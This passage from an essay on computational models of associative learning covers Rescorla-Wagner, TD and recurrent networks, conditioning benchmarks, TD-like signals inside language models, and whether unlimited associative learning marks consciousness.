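The Rescorla-Wagner rule adds the strengths of the stimuli present to make its prediction, so if A and B each have a strength of v, the compound has 2v. When the three kinds of trial are equally common, the squared errors add up to 2(1 − v)² + (2v)², which is smallest at v = 1/3. The compound then has a strength of 2/3, so the model responds most to the compound, while the animal learns to respond to it least. Doubling the number of compound trials lowers the strengths to 1/5 and 2/5, but the compound is still twice as strong as either part. The TD model and the Kalman filter also add stimulus values, so they have the same problem.

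One possible solution is to count the experimental chamber as a stimulus, as modellers do to explain why a tone gains little strength when shocks are just as common without it. If the chamber has a strength of 2 and A and B have −1 each, the model predicts all three kinds of trial correctly, but it also predicts the strongest response in the empty chamber. If time in the empty chamber counts as a fourth kind of trial, unrewarded and as common as the others, the best-fitting strengths are 1/2 for the chamber and 0 for A and B, so the model predicts the same response on every trial.

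The usual remedy is to add a configural cue, an input that is on only when A and B occur together. With strengths of 1 for A, 1 for B and −2 for the configural cue, the total is 1 for A or B alone and 0 for the two together, as required.

| Trial | Food | A and B only | With the chamber | With a configural cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| B alone | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B together | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
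| Empty chamber | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The Rescorla-Wagner rule can learn these strengths by itself once the cue exists. With αβ = 0.2, the prediction for the compound falls below the prediction for A after three trials of each kind. After 20 of each, the predictions are 0.74 for A and B and 0.08 for the compound. But someone has to supply the cue, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of stimuli.

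With configural cues, the Rescorla-Wagner rule also predicts that negative patterning is much harder to learn than a biconditional discrimination, but Harris, Livesey and colleagues reported in 2008 that it is easier. In a biconditional discrimination, food follows A with C and B with D but not A with D or B with C. Each stimulus is followed by food half the time, so the strengths of the individual stimuli cannot distinguish the rewarded pairs from the others. If each pair has its own configural cue, the rule learns quickly. After five trials with each pair, it predicts 0.85 for the rewarded pairs and 0.07 for the others. After five trials of each kind in negative patterning, it predicts 0.34 for A and 0.19 for the compound. Changing the salience of the configural cues changes how fast the rule learns each discrimination, but not which one it learns faster.

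A network can build a configural cue instead of receiving one. Suppose it has one hidden unit, which stands between the inputs and the output and whose activity is

h = max(0, A + B − 1)

Here A and B are 1 when the stimulus is present and 0 otherwise. The unit is silent for either stimulus alone and has an activity of 1 for both, so an output of A + B − 2h solves negative patterning. Training can also set the weights inside h. Gradient descent gives the Rescorla-Wagner rule for a single linear unit. Here it changes the weight from A to the hidden unit by η × δ × u whenever A is present and the unit is active, where u is the weight from the hidden unit to the output. If u is −0.5 and the compound has an error of −0.5, a learning rate of 0.2 raises that weight by 0.05, and the unit then responds more strongly to the compound. If the starting weights leave the unit silent for every stimulus,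 its weights never change.

### Scoring the classic models on thirty experiments

Patterning is one of many things a model should explain. *CCNLab* (Bhattasali, Tomov and Gershman, 2021) turned 30 published conditioning experiments into a public test, choosing them from the list that Alonso and Schmajuk had agreed with their contributors. At each time step, the software gives a model the stimuli present, their strengths, the context and whether the US is occurring, and the model returns a response. It then averages the responses in the same way as the original experiment and correlates them with the animals' data, so 1 is a perfect match and −1 a perfect reversal. If there are only two data points, it instead compares the ratio between the two groups in the model with the ratio in the animals.

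Bhattasali and colleagues tested the Rescorla-Wagner model, the Kalman filter and the TD model without tuning the parameters to each experiment. They report that other parameter settings made little difference.

| Experiment | Rescorla-Wagner | Kalman filter | TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing and blocking | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Positive patterning (food only after the compound) | −0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
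| Negative patterning | −0.64 | −0.63 | 0.75 |
| Biconditional discrimination | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Overexpectation | −1.00 | −0.99 | 0.87 |
| Second-order conditioning | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Sensory preconditioning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Reinstatement | −0.71 | −0.70 | −0.82 |
| Renewal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Spontaneous recovery | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Average over all categories | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

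None of the three models reproduced renewal, in which an extinguished response returns when the animal moves to a different context, or reinstatement, in which it returns after the US occurs alone. All three also scored zero on relative validity, in which animals respond less to a stimulus when others predict the US better, and in an experiment on latent inhibition.

Some of the scores are hard to believe. The Rescorla-Wagner rule scored −1.00 on overexpectation, which it famously predicts, and −0.82 on positive patterning, where the best sum gives 1/3 to each stimulus and 2/3 to the compound, the right order. A short training phase might explain the first result. If A and B have each reached only 0.4 when the compound trials begin, their sum is 0.8, and the compound trials raise both strengths when they should lower them. The rule's score of 0.97 on spontaneous recovery is also suspiciously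 high, because the rule cannot bring an extinguished response back after a pause. The score is a correlation, so it can be high when the rest of the curve matches.

The TD model's 0.75 on negative patterning is weak evidence that it solved the problem, because its predictions are also sums. The failures are most convincing where the equations give us reason to expect them, as with sensory preconditioning.

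### Learning what to remember

Networks can learn what to remember, as well as learning configural cues. A recurrent neural network feeds its units' activity back into them at the next time step, so traces of past inputs can persist, and training can determine which ones do. In *From Eye-blinks to State Construction*, Rafiee, Abbas and colleagues (2020) designed three test problems based on conditioning to measure how well this works when the learner must update its predictions at every time step, as an animal does.

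The first is trace conditioning. A CS lasts four steps, a gap follows, and the US lasts two. The interval from the start of the CS to the start of the US varies randomly around an average of 10, 20 or 30 steps, and irrelevant stimuli come and go throughout. The learner uses the TD rule. Rafiee and colleagues compared three kinds of memory. Microstimuli and a similar set of fading traces were designed by hand, with a decay rate that suited the interval. An echo state network is a recurrent network with random, fixed connections, and only its output weights are learned. The remaining networks learned their connections, and included a simple recurrent network and two gated networks, LSTM and GRU, whose units learn when to keep their contents and when to overwrite them.

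Training a recurrent network requires finding out which earlier events contributed to an error. One method stores the last few moments and sends the error back through them. If it stores five moments, it cannot credit an event that happened six moments ago. Real-time recurrent learning has no such cut-off because it keeps a running record of how every connection has affected the network's present state. However, the computation needed at each step grows with the fourth power of the number of units, so doubling the units multiplies it by about 16.

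| Memory | Average interval 10 | Average interval 20 | Average interval 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microstimuli and fading traces | Good | Good | Good |
| Echo state network | Good | Worse | Little better than no memory |
| Simple recurrent network | Good | Poor | Poor |
| LSTM and GRU, error sent back a limited distance | Good | Good if the distance is at least 20 steps | Poor, even with 40 steps |
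| LSTM, real-time recurrent learning | Good | Good | Good |

The hand-designed memories did as well as any of the learned ones and took far less computation. The other two problems need more than a memory. In noisy patterning, each trial presents a pattern of eight stimuli, each on or off, and the US follows only certain patterns, such as the first, third, sixth and seventh on and the others off. Ten irrelevant stimuli accompany them, and the outcome is wrong on a tenth of trials. Microstimuli represent each stimulus separately, so, like the Rescorla-Wagner rule, they cannot represent a pattern as a whole, and Rafiee and colleagues did not test them on this problem. Gated networks learned the easier versions but did worse with more patterns or more irrelevant stimuli.

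Trace patterning requires both recognising a pattern and bridging a gap. The hand-designed memories did poorly at every interval. When the interval averaged 20 or 30 steps, none of the methods, including the networks with real-time recurrent learning, learned accurate predictions in five million time steps. That is about 40,000 trials of roughly 120 to 130 steps each. Rafiee and colleagues note that animals learn eyeblink conditioning in a few hundred trials.

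Giving the networks a fading trace of each stimulus as an additional input restored some of the hand-built memory. This helped a great deal in trace conditioning and made performance depend much less on how far back in time the error was propagated. It helped less in trace patterning.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that the better training method needs. *Scalable Real-Time Recurrent Learning Using Columnar-Constructive Networks* (2023) used trace patterning as a test, with intervals of 24 to 36 steps. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared two kinds of recurrent unit on trace conditioning and found that the newer kind, trace units, was often more accurate and never worse. In *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, Irie, Gopalakrishnan and Schmidhuber (2023) used video-game worlds that require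 memory. After 1.2 billion frames of play, their system matched or beat two well-known systems trained for 10 billion. They also warned that the method becomes complicated when a network has several recurrent layers.

### Networks trained like mice

Recurrent networks can also replace the hidden knowledge that some models of dopamine assume. In 2017 Starkweather and colleagues gave mice an odor and then, 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, a drop of liquid. In one version the drop always came, and the dopamine response was smaller the later it came, as expected if the mouse grew surer with every moment that the drop was about to arrive. In the other version the drop failed to come on a tenth of trials, and the response grew with the delay. The longer a mouse waits in this version, the more likely it is that no drop is coming. Just before the last possible moment, the chance that a drop is still on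 its way has fallen from 90 to about 30 per cent, so a drop that comes then is a surprise.

A TD model reproduces both patterns if it learns from belief states, the probabilities of being at each point in the task, but the modeller then has to supply the task's structure and all its probabilities. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, replaced the beliefs with a recurrent network of 50 gated units. Every fifth of a second, the network received only two inputs, whether the odor was present and whether the reward was present, and it was trained only to reduce the TD error.

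After training, the networks' errors were nearly identical to those of the belief model in both versions of the task. Hennig and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the units' activity accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in the beliefs in the first version and 67 per cent in the second, compared with 38 and 41 per cent before training. The training signal was a single number, the value, whereas the beliefs consisted of 25 numbers. Individual units also came to respond at particular times after the odor or the reward, less precisely at longer delays. The microstimuli in earlier TD models have this property by design.

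However, even networks with only two units produced errors that matched dopamine, although the beliefs were harder to recover from them. Random networks whose connections never changed did nearly as well, provided Hennig and colleagues chose the overall strength of the connections carefully and trained the final weights. So we can't tell from a dopamine record that fits a belief model whether the animal computes beliefs, has learned a task-specific memory or reads a general-purpose one.

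In the version with omitted rewards, a trained network settled back to its resting state soon after the last moment a drop could come, 14 steps after the odor. Random networks took around 200 steps, whether after an odor or a reward. Hennig and colleagues suggest looking for the same contrast in the brain. Activity in the cortex should last longer after odors than after rewards if the brain learns its memory for the task, and about equally long if the memory is general. Some evidence already suggests that the prefrontal cortex is involved. When experimenters switched off part of it in mice, the dopamine responses in the version with omitted rewards came to look like those in the version without omissions, as if the animals no longer took empty trials into account.

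The networks also reproduced a second experiment, in which rewards were small or large for five trials at a time and mice had to infer the size from the drops they received. Similar networks have since done well on Qian and colleagues' experiment with extra rewards, but not on Jeong and colleagues' experiment on relearning. Even the networks that succeed learn much more slowly than mice. Each of Hennig and colleagues' networks trained on a session of 10,000 trials, repeated up to 150 times.

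### Prediction errors inside language models

A language model is trained to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it may also learn by prediction error when a text presents it with a conditioning-like problem. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) examines this possibility through the mathematics of attention, the part of the network that stores links between items in a text and retrieves them by similarity. In one variant, DeltaNet, the rule that updates this store is exactly the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with the stored item's "key" as the stimulus and its "value" as the US. DeltaNet therefore shows blocking, whereas variants without an error term do not. In DeltaNet, pretraining the first cue for n trials reduces what the second cue gains by a fraction 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, where α is the learning rate. For α = 0.2 and 20 trials, the reduction is 0.988, the same as when pretraining left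 X with 0.006 instead of 0.50.

Qiao separates this algebra from measurements on trained networks, since the algebra only restates the rule. In the trained networks, cues still competed in the error-correcting variants but not in the others, and extinguished associations did not recover. Softmax attention, the standard form, has no exact counterpart among the conditioning models, so the result does not carry over to most language models. The formula also assumes that a compound's key is the sum of the keys of its parts. But training sets the keys, and an earlier layer could in principle give the compound its own key, which would be a learned configural cue.

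Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B, a language model that uses standard attention. The model played a game of two successive choices for points, 30 rounds at a time, with the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. A learner that used TD errors described its choices better than one that counted only immediate reward. They then trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal activity into features, and one feature in the 34th of the model's 80 layers had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error. Setting that feature to zero made the model play worse and less like a TD learner, whereas removing the feature least related to the error did not make its choices less like a TD learner's. In a second task, the model predicted the moves of another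 program on a grid, and removing four TD-like features did much more harm than removing four unrelated ones. In a third task, which had no reward, the model read a long sequence of items generated by a random walk on a network, and removing the most TD-like feature reduced its accuracy at predicting the next item from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. These interventions are better evidence than the correlations alone, but they do not show how the model computes the signal. Demircan and colleagues add that each autoencoder was specific to its task, that they tested only one family of models, and that the match with TD learning was imperfect.

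Llama's designers did not build in a TD rule or train the model on rewards for this purpose. It was trained by correcting its predictions of text, and the TD-like signal helped with that. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, an unpublished philosophical draft, takes such systems as partial support for the old view that learning is the gradual correction of associations. Richard Sutton, who helped to invent the TD model, has objected that "supervised learning is not something that happens in nature", because nobody supplies animals with the right answers. Rothschild replies that a learner can construct its own corrections, as the TD model does when it uses its next prediction to correct its present one. But he regards error correction as only one component of the networks' success, which also depends on architectures far richer than the associationists had in mind and on much more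 training data than any person encounters.

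## How the algorithms score on the five features

The definition of unlimited associative learning could require a learner to pass a separate test for each of the five features, to show all five in a single task, or to keep learning new associations almost without limit. The table applies the first and easiest standard to four learners: the Rescorla-Wagner model, the TD model with a representation that the modeller designs (such as microstimuli), a TD learner that, like the five-line program, also stores which event leads to which, and a recurrent network trained by the TD error.

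| Feature | Rescorla-Wagner | TD, hand-built representation | TD with learned transitions | Recurrent network trained by TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound stimuli | Yes if the modeller supplies an input for the combination | Yes if the modeller supplies an input for the combination | Yes if the modeller supplies the combination as an event | Yes: training can build the combination, though slowly |
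| Novel stimuli | Yes if the modeller supplies an input | Yes if the modeller supplies an input | Yes if the modeller supplies a new event | Yes if the modeller supplies inputs for its features |
| Second-order conditioning | No: it predicts inhibition | Yes: the trained CS causes an error when it starts | Yes: value passes along the stored chain | Yes: the error is the same |
| Trace conditioning | No: a trial has no duration | Yes if the modeller supplies a memory that spans the gap | Yes if the modeller supplies events that fill the gap | Yes: it can learn what to remember across short gaps |
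| Rewritable value | No: V changes only when the CS is present | No: V changes only around the time of the CS | Yes if the modeller supplies the food's new worth | No: the value is stored in its weights |

The novelty row isn't a plain yes because a program can learn only about events it has an input for. A new input passes the test easily because it starts with no strength and no history. But a new combination of old inputs can have a value before any training. If red already predicts food, so does the first red square shown to a model, and the square therefore isn't novel in the sense that Birch and colleagues require.

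The Rescorla-Wagner column could be scored more generously. A modeller can let a trained CS count as a US by setting λ for the new stimulus to the value of the old one, but this amounts to adding the TD rule by hand. A modeller can also put a CS and a later US into the same trial and call the result trace conditioning, but, as Rivi, Ponkshe and colleagues note in *Trace conditioning*, the model doesn't specify how a stimulus is represented after it ends.

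The recurrent network's last score also has an exception, because Hennig and colleagues' networks adjusted when the reward size switched. However, they had been trained on this kind of change.

The scores for compounds depend on what counts as evidence. Bronfman and colleagues give the example of an animal that learns that A and B each bring something bad but together bring something good. A Rescorla-Wagner learner can manage this without an input for the combination, provided the chamber counts as a stimulus. With strengths of −3 for the chamber and 2 each for A and B, it predicts −1 for A or B alone and 1 for the pair. But Bronfman and colleagues also require the animal not to respond to the same features in a different arrangement, which is harder. If red squares and blue circles bring food, and red circles and blue squares do not, the task is a biconditional discrimination, which a learner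 cannot solve by adding up the strengths of the separate features.

The definition has changed again since 2020. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, regroup the features into four capacities and call them jointly necessary for attributing UAL to an animal. Novelty is now part of learning about compounds, and an animal must be able to learn that the same thing is good in one environment, bad in a second and neutral in a third. If a tone is good in one room and bad in another, and the reverse is true of a light, the problem is the same as with the red squares, so the first two learners would need an input for each pairing of stimulus and room.

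Jablonka and Ginsburg also tie UAL to goal-directed behavior, in which an animal represents the outcome of its action and represents that outcome as a goal. The learners in the table only make predictions. A modeller could list "press the lever" as an event, let the third learner store what it leads to, and add a line of code that picks the action with the highest value. These changes would be small, but the modeller would again have to make them.

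### Conditioning in circuits and cells

Plain conditioning, without any of the five features, does not require a computer. *Organic Electrochemical Transistors for Neuromorphic Devices and Applications*, a review of components whose conductance depends on the signals they have received, describes a circuit that van de Burgt and colleagues published in 2017. One electrical pulse represents a bell, another represents the sight of food, and the circuit's output represents salivation. When the two pulses arrive close together, the connection from the bell input to the output strengthens, and afterwards the bell pulse alone produces the output.

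A bacterium can do something similar. *Using Sub-Network Combinations to Scale Up an Enumeration Method* describes a system that Zhang and colleagues built from genes in *E. coli*, with two AND gates, an OR gate and a one-bit memory. The first AND gate sets the memory when the bell and the food occur together. The second passes a signal when the bell occurs and the memory is set. The OR gate produces the response to either the food or that signal. Only the food triggers the response before training, but afterwards the bell does too.

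The four-element circuit is enough for the demonstration, but it leaves out most of what the earlier sections describe. Its memory has no intermediate strength and, as described, doesn't switch off when the bell comes without food. The first gate needs the bell and the food at the same time, so the circuit cannot learn when there is a gap between them. The circuit also computes no prediction error, so a second bell with its own gates would condition fully even if the first already predicted the food.

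Other researchers look for learning in gene networks, where the products of some genes switch others on or off, that nobody designed to learn. *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* treats a stress such as heat or a toxic chemical as the US, because it changes the activity of many genes at once, and a stimulus that causes little response as a possible CS. *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models* used 35 models of real biological networks and tested every choice of one element as the US, one as the CS and one as the response. A network of 20 elements has 20 × 19 × 18, or 6,840, such choices. Some of these will resemble conditioning by luck, so the study's 500 random networks are an important comparison.

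The connections in these models do not change, so any memory must lie in the pattern of activity. According to the preprint *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, particular further stimuli can erase the memories. This is rewriting in a sense, but a person has to search for the stimulus that erases a given memory, whereas in outcome devaluation the spoiled food itself causes the rewriting.

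Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) report in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence* that training also changes, roughly, how much such a network does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. This change in the network's organisation doesn't give it any of the missing features.

There is no obvious reason for associative learning to need neurons. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* points out that chemical reactions can in principle carry out any computation. Evidence from living cells is weaker. The single-celled *Paramecium* appeared to learn to avoid a vibration that came with an electric shock, but the experiment did not rule out that shocks made it more responsive in general.

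Individual UAL features also appear in simple nervous systems. Rivi and colleagues cite evidence that *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, can learn across a gap of seconds, and that the pond snail *Lymnaea* can link a taste with a bad outcome that follows minutes or hours later. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* describes cats without a midbrain or forebrain that learned which of two tones predicted a shock, and then learned the reverse. The cats learned the first discrimination slowly, so they do not show the quick change that the fifth feature requires.

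### All five in one task

Birch and colleagues expect the features to occur together in nature. They argue that an animal that recognises patterns can complete a pattern from one part, as when a rustle and a smell suggest a whole predator. If the complete pattern has a value, linking something new to the part is already a form of second-order conditioning. Comparing two patterns means holding the first in memory while examining the second, as trace conditioning also requires. And because a predator can suddenly appear at a food source, this learning would be of little use if its values couldn't change.

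They predict an imperfect correlation between the features. The worm learns across gaps but has never shown learning about a compound as a whole, which is consistent with that prediction. It does show that, in animals as in programs, evidence for one feature does not prove the presence of another.

A joint test might first pair a sound with food. The experimenter would then present a new pattern, XY, made of X and Y, followed by an empty gap and the sound, but no food. X and Y would each appear alone just as often, without the sound. Finally, the experimenter would spoil the food and present XY again. An animal that combined the features would learn to respond to XY but not to X or Y alone, and would stop responding to XY once the food was spoiled.

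The five-line program can handle a compound or a gap separately, but not both at once. Suppose its list of events contains X, Y, XY, the sound and the food, and every pairing occurs 20 times. If the sound follows XY immediately, the program gives XY a value of 0.98 and gives X and Y values of 0. If there is a gap between XY and the sound, the modeller can add "gap" to the list so that the program can learn across it. The program then learns that XY leads to the gap, the gap to the sound and the sound to the food, and it gives XY a value of 0.97. But the gap also follows X and Y when they come alone, and the gap event is the same whatever came before it, so X and Y get values of 0.97 too.

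The modeller can fix this by listing "gap after XY", "gap after X" and "gap after Y" as three separate events. XY then has a value of 0.97 and its parts have 0. If the food's worth changes from 1 to −1, XY's value becomes −0.97. The modeller doesn't have to change the food's worth by hand. If illness is on the list with a worth of −10, a single pairing of food with illness has the same effect. So the program can pass the joint test, but the modeller has to name both the pattern and the memory of it.

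A recurrent network should be able to learn such a memory instead. In Rafiee and colleagues' trace patterning problem, which combined patterns with gaps, none of the methods succeeded at the longer intervals, even though the problem had no second-order stage or change of value. *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases* (2024) criticises many earlier brain-like models for assuming that each neuron responds to a single stimulus, whereas real stimuli produce overlapping patterns across many neurons. The paper's network learns to link one pattern with another. Vafidis and Rangel (2025) report in *Trace conditioning* that after 500 training trials it had learned all its pairs across short gaps but struggled with longer ones.

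No one appears to have published an experiment, with animals or machines, that runs the whole sequence. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, which Jablonka co-wrote, says that even the separate abilities still need testing in some of the oldest fish lineages. But researchers have combined two or three features, in some cases long before 2020, so Birch and colleagues overstated slightly when they said the features were always studied separately.

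| Work | Animals | What it combined | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Temporal encoding in trace conditioning* (1995) | Rats | A gap of 5 seconds, then second-order conditioning with the new stimulus second | Compounds, revaluation |
| *Novel sensory preconditioning procedures identify a specific role for the hippocampus* | Rats | Pairs of lights and sounds, then conditioning across a gap | Second-order conditioning, revaluation |
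| Coureaud, Colombel and colleagues (2022), in *Higher-order trace conditioning in newborn rabbits* | Newborn rabbits | Second-order conditioning across 30 seconds | Compounds, revaluation |
| *The basolateral amygdala complex and perirhinal cortex represent focal and peripheral states* | Rats | Sensory preconditioning, then shock 10 seconds after one of the stimuli | Compounds, second-order conditioning, revaluation |

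The rabbit result comes closest to second-order trace conditioning, because the gap separated the two stimuli. But Coureaud and colleagues used odors, and Birch and colleagues point out, in discussing bees and flies, that one can rarely be sure an odor has gone when the next event begins.

Testing features together has also revealed a result that separate tests could not. *Higher-Order Conditioning*, a review, reports that rats respond less to a CS trained with a gap than to one trained without, as expected, but that the first CS is better at conditioning a further stimulus. *The Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conditioned Behavior* says the standard accounts cannot explain this.

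The TD model is one of the accounts in trouble, because it can predict that the gap weakens second-order conditioning or makes no difference, but not that it helps. In this model, the new stimulus is trained by the rise in prediction when the old one starts, which is γ times the old one's value. With one signal for each stimulus and ten moments between the CS and the US, the CS settled at 0.12 after trace conditioning and 0.59 after delay conditioning, so with γ = 0.9 the rises are 0.11 and 0.53. With a serial compound that continues through the gap, the value at the start of the CS is 0.35 either way. *The Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conditioned Behavior* suggests that a rat stores how intense its memory of the CS was when food came. On this account, that memory is faint after a gap, and so is the memory of the CS that the new stimulus later brings to mind, so the two match better than they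 would without a gap.

Another problem with the joint test is that normal rats might fail its last stage. Rats kept responding to a second-order tone after Holland and Rescorla had spoiled the food, and extinguishing the stimulus in the middle of the chain instead gave opposite results in rats and pigeons. If rats have all five features and still fail, the test is flawed. The five-line program would pass both versions, so passing would be weaker evidence that a learner resembles a rat than it first appears.

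### A billion compounds

The third standard is that the learning should be open-ended, with more possible associations than an animal could form in a lifetime. The number of possible compounds grows quickly enough with the number of features to meet this standard. If an animal registers 30 features, each present or absent, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. Encountering them all at one per second would take 34 years, and with 40 features it would take about 35,000 years.

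A linear learner has 30 weights for these 30 features, or 31 if the chamber is included. It assigns a value to each of the billion compounds, including those it was never trained on, by adding up the weights. But open-endedness requires more than having a response to anything.

The right weights can even make the learner respond to one compound and no others. Each feature in the compound gets a weight of 1 and every other feature gets −1. A compound with 12 features then scores 12 and every other combination scores 11 or less, so a learner that responds only to scores above 11.5 responds to that compound alone. A linear unit with such a cut-off is a perceptron, an early kind of artificial neural network. Dawson shows in *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning* that the perceptron is formally equivalent to the Rescorla-Wagner model, although the two can make different predictions about experiments.

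The limit appears when the learner must respond only to two compounds, such as red squares and blue circles. Whatever the weights, the values of these two add up to the same total as the values of red circles and blue squares. So if red squares and blue circles are both above the cut-off, at least one of the other two must be as well. The same holds for any two compounds that differ in two or more features, so 30 weights can single out any one compound in a billion but not, in general, a pair.

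Adding an input for every pair of features brings the total to 465 weights and solves the problem of the red squares. It doesn't solve a problem in which food comes when an odd number of three features is present, because that needs an input for the three together, and there are 4,060 possible triples. A modeller could instead give each compound its own entry in a table. At four bytes each, the billion or so entries would take up 4.3 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A learner using this table could tell all the compounds apart, but what it learned about one wouldn't carry over to any other. A bee that had found nectar in a yellow flower with five petals would have to learn about a yellow flower with six from scratch.

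An open-ended learner has to distinguish compounds that differ in value and generalise across those that do not. A network with hidden units does some of each, and its training determines which compounds it distinguishes. But networks and brains both have finite capacity. Storing an independent good-or-bad value for every combination of 100 features would take 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) bits of memory. No learner can have that much, so "unlimited" has to refer to which associations an animal could form, not how many it could hold.

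An experimenter could test that by drawing 100 compounds at random, training the animal or the program on each, and checking that it still responds correctly to the earlier ones and to rearrangements of their features. A learner that could learn only 95 per cent of compounds would have less than a 1 per cent chance of passing all 100. Chains of conditioning would need a similar test. The plain TD model would do badly on it, because without food at the end of the chain its values had fallen to 0.05 by the third link.

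## Whether machine success undermines the marker of consciousness

Three claims about unlimited associative learning (UAL) can't all be true:

- UAL is sufficient for consciousness.
- A modest program has UAL.
- That program is not conscious.

Three claims can't all be true: unlimited associative learning is sufficient for consciousness, some programs are capable of it, and those programs aren't conscious. A five-line learning program lends some support to the second claim, although its learning isn't open-ended, and hardly anyone wants to call it conscious. Most of the debate has therefore been about the first claim, which Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka make only with qualifications.

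### From eight hallmarks to one marker

Birch and colleagues list eight capacities, which they call hallmarks of consciousness, and suggest that researchers who disagree about much else can agree that a living organism with all eight is conscious. They then argue that UAL requires all eight. The long list makes the first claim easier to accept, since nobody has to agree that any single hallmark is necessary.

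Language or art would also have served as a marker, but it would show only that consciousness is at least as old as modern humans, which nobody doubts. Birch and colleagues wanted a marker that many animals might have. For each hallmark, the table gives their reasons for thinking that UAL needs it and what the five-line program has.

| Hallmark | Why an animal with UAL would need it | What the program has |
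|---|---|---|
| Global access, in which perception, memory and evaluation share information | To combine information from several senses | One table of probabilities that every calculation uses |
| Binding, or perceiving a blue box and not just blueness and boxness | To form a compound stimulus | A compound that the modeller lists as an event |
| Selective attention | To pick a stimulus out from the background | Nothing, because it receives only the listed events |
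| Intentionality, or representing the world and one's own body | To store links between stimuli | Entries that stand for events because the modeller chose them to |
| Integration over time | To learn chains of associations | A gap that the modeller lists as an event |
| An evaluative system | To learn from reward and punishment | A list of what each event is worth |
| Agency and embodiment | To select actions and learn about them | Nothing |
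| Telling self from other | To separate the effects of its own actions from other events | Nothing |

If the second step covers every possible learner, the program contradicts it by passing tests for all five features without attention, actions or a body. The program doesn't affect the first step, because it lacks some of the hallmarks and so can't show that the full set is insufficient.

In *Assessing unlimited associative learning as a transition marker*, Irvine (2021) criticises the second step without relying on machines. She argues that for several hallmarks, the matching feature of UAL is little more than an experimental test of the hallmark. Compound learning tests binding, trace conditioning tests integration over time, and reward learning tests evaluation. She thinks associative learning is a poor test of agency, embodiment and telling self from other. These capacities amount to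 an animal representing its own body as it moves through space and choosing actions to reach goals, which experimenters could study directly. The program fits her division well, since it has none of the hallmarks that she thinks UAL tracks badly.

Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) reply to nine commentaries in *The learning-consciousness connection*. They answer that an animal with no three-dimensional map of its surroundings might still experience smells and touches, but maintain that UAL does require an animal to distinguish sensations it has caused from those it hasn't. That is plausible for an animal, because almost every movement changes what it senses. The program never acts, so it has no self-caused inputs to distinguish. The requirement seems to come from having to learn while moving about in the world, not from the five features themselves.

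### Learning and awareness in people

If UAL requires capacities that are enough for experience, nobody should be able to perform UAL on a stimulus they don't experience. Birch and colleagues accept this consequence and propose testing it in people, who can report what they experienced.

The best-known evidence concerns trace conditioning. In 1998 Clark and Squire showed volunteers a silent film while tones came before puffs of air to the eye, with a gap between tone and puff. Only the volunteers who noticed that the tone predicted the puff learned to blink at the tone. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness* (Gottlieb, 2024) also describes a follow-up from 2000 by Manns, Clark and Squire. Volunteers who had to predict the air puff learned to blink at the tone, but those who had to predict their own blinks did not.

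These volunteers differed in whether they knew how the tone and the puff were related. The UAL framework is about experiencing the tone, so the studies are at best indirect evidence about it, because a person can hear a tone without noticing that it predicts anything.

They also leave open whether awareness or attention made the difference. Droege, Schwob and Weiss (2021), in *Fishnition*, argue that the film drew attention away from the tones and so prevented both learning and awareness. They think that without a distraction, simple circuits that detect when two signals coincide could form the association, so success at trace conditioning is not enough to show consciousness. They suggest a different sign of consciousness, which is that an animal concentrating on a task fails to learn an association it would otherwise learn easily.

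A program can imitate the effect of distraction too. Suppose a film takes up 95 per cent of the program's fixed capacity, and the program multiplies the tone's learning rate by the remaining 5 per cent. The rate falls from 0.2 to 0.01, and after 20 pairings the tone's value is 0.18 instead of 0.99. The program would look distracted because this multiplication had slowed its learning.

Other findings suggest that trace conditioning can occur without awareness. Arzi and colleagues reported it in sleeping people in 2012, and Droege and colleagues mention evidence of it with masked stimuli (shown so that people don't notice them) and in patients in a vegetative state. None of this is decisive. Sleepers sometimes dream, so sleep doesn't rule out experience. In 2009, Bekinschtein and colleagues interpreted trace conditioning in patients with disorders of consciousness as a possible sign that some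 of them were partly conscious. Readers who already trust the marker can take such a result as evidence that the patients are conscious, while readers who are confident that the patients are unconscious can take it as evidence against the marker.

Lovibond and Shanks argued in 2002 that there was little convincing evidence of human conditioning without awareness, even in delay conditioning. In later studies, people reported on every trial how strongly they expected the US, and the learned response tended to appear together with the expectation. If this holds in general, awareness accompanies both simple and more advanced conditioning in people. The human evidence would then give no reason to treat UAL as special.

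Birch and colleagues cite two further studies in support of their view. Skora and colleagues (2021) found evidence that people must be aware of the stimuli to learn which of their actions lead to rewards. Travers, Frith and Shea (2018) reported that people need awareness to learn quickly which visual cues matter, a finding that bears on the fifth feature, rewritable value. However, Birch's *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (2019) lists two studies, from 2008 and 2014, that found people could learn from the consequences of their actions even when they could not consciously see the stimuli.

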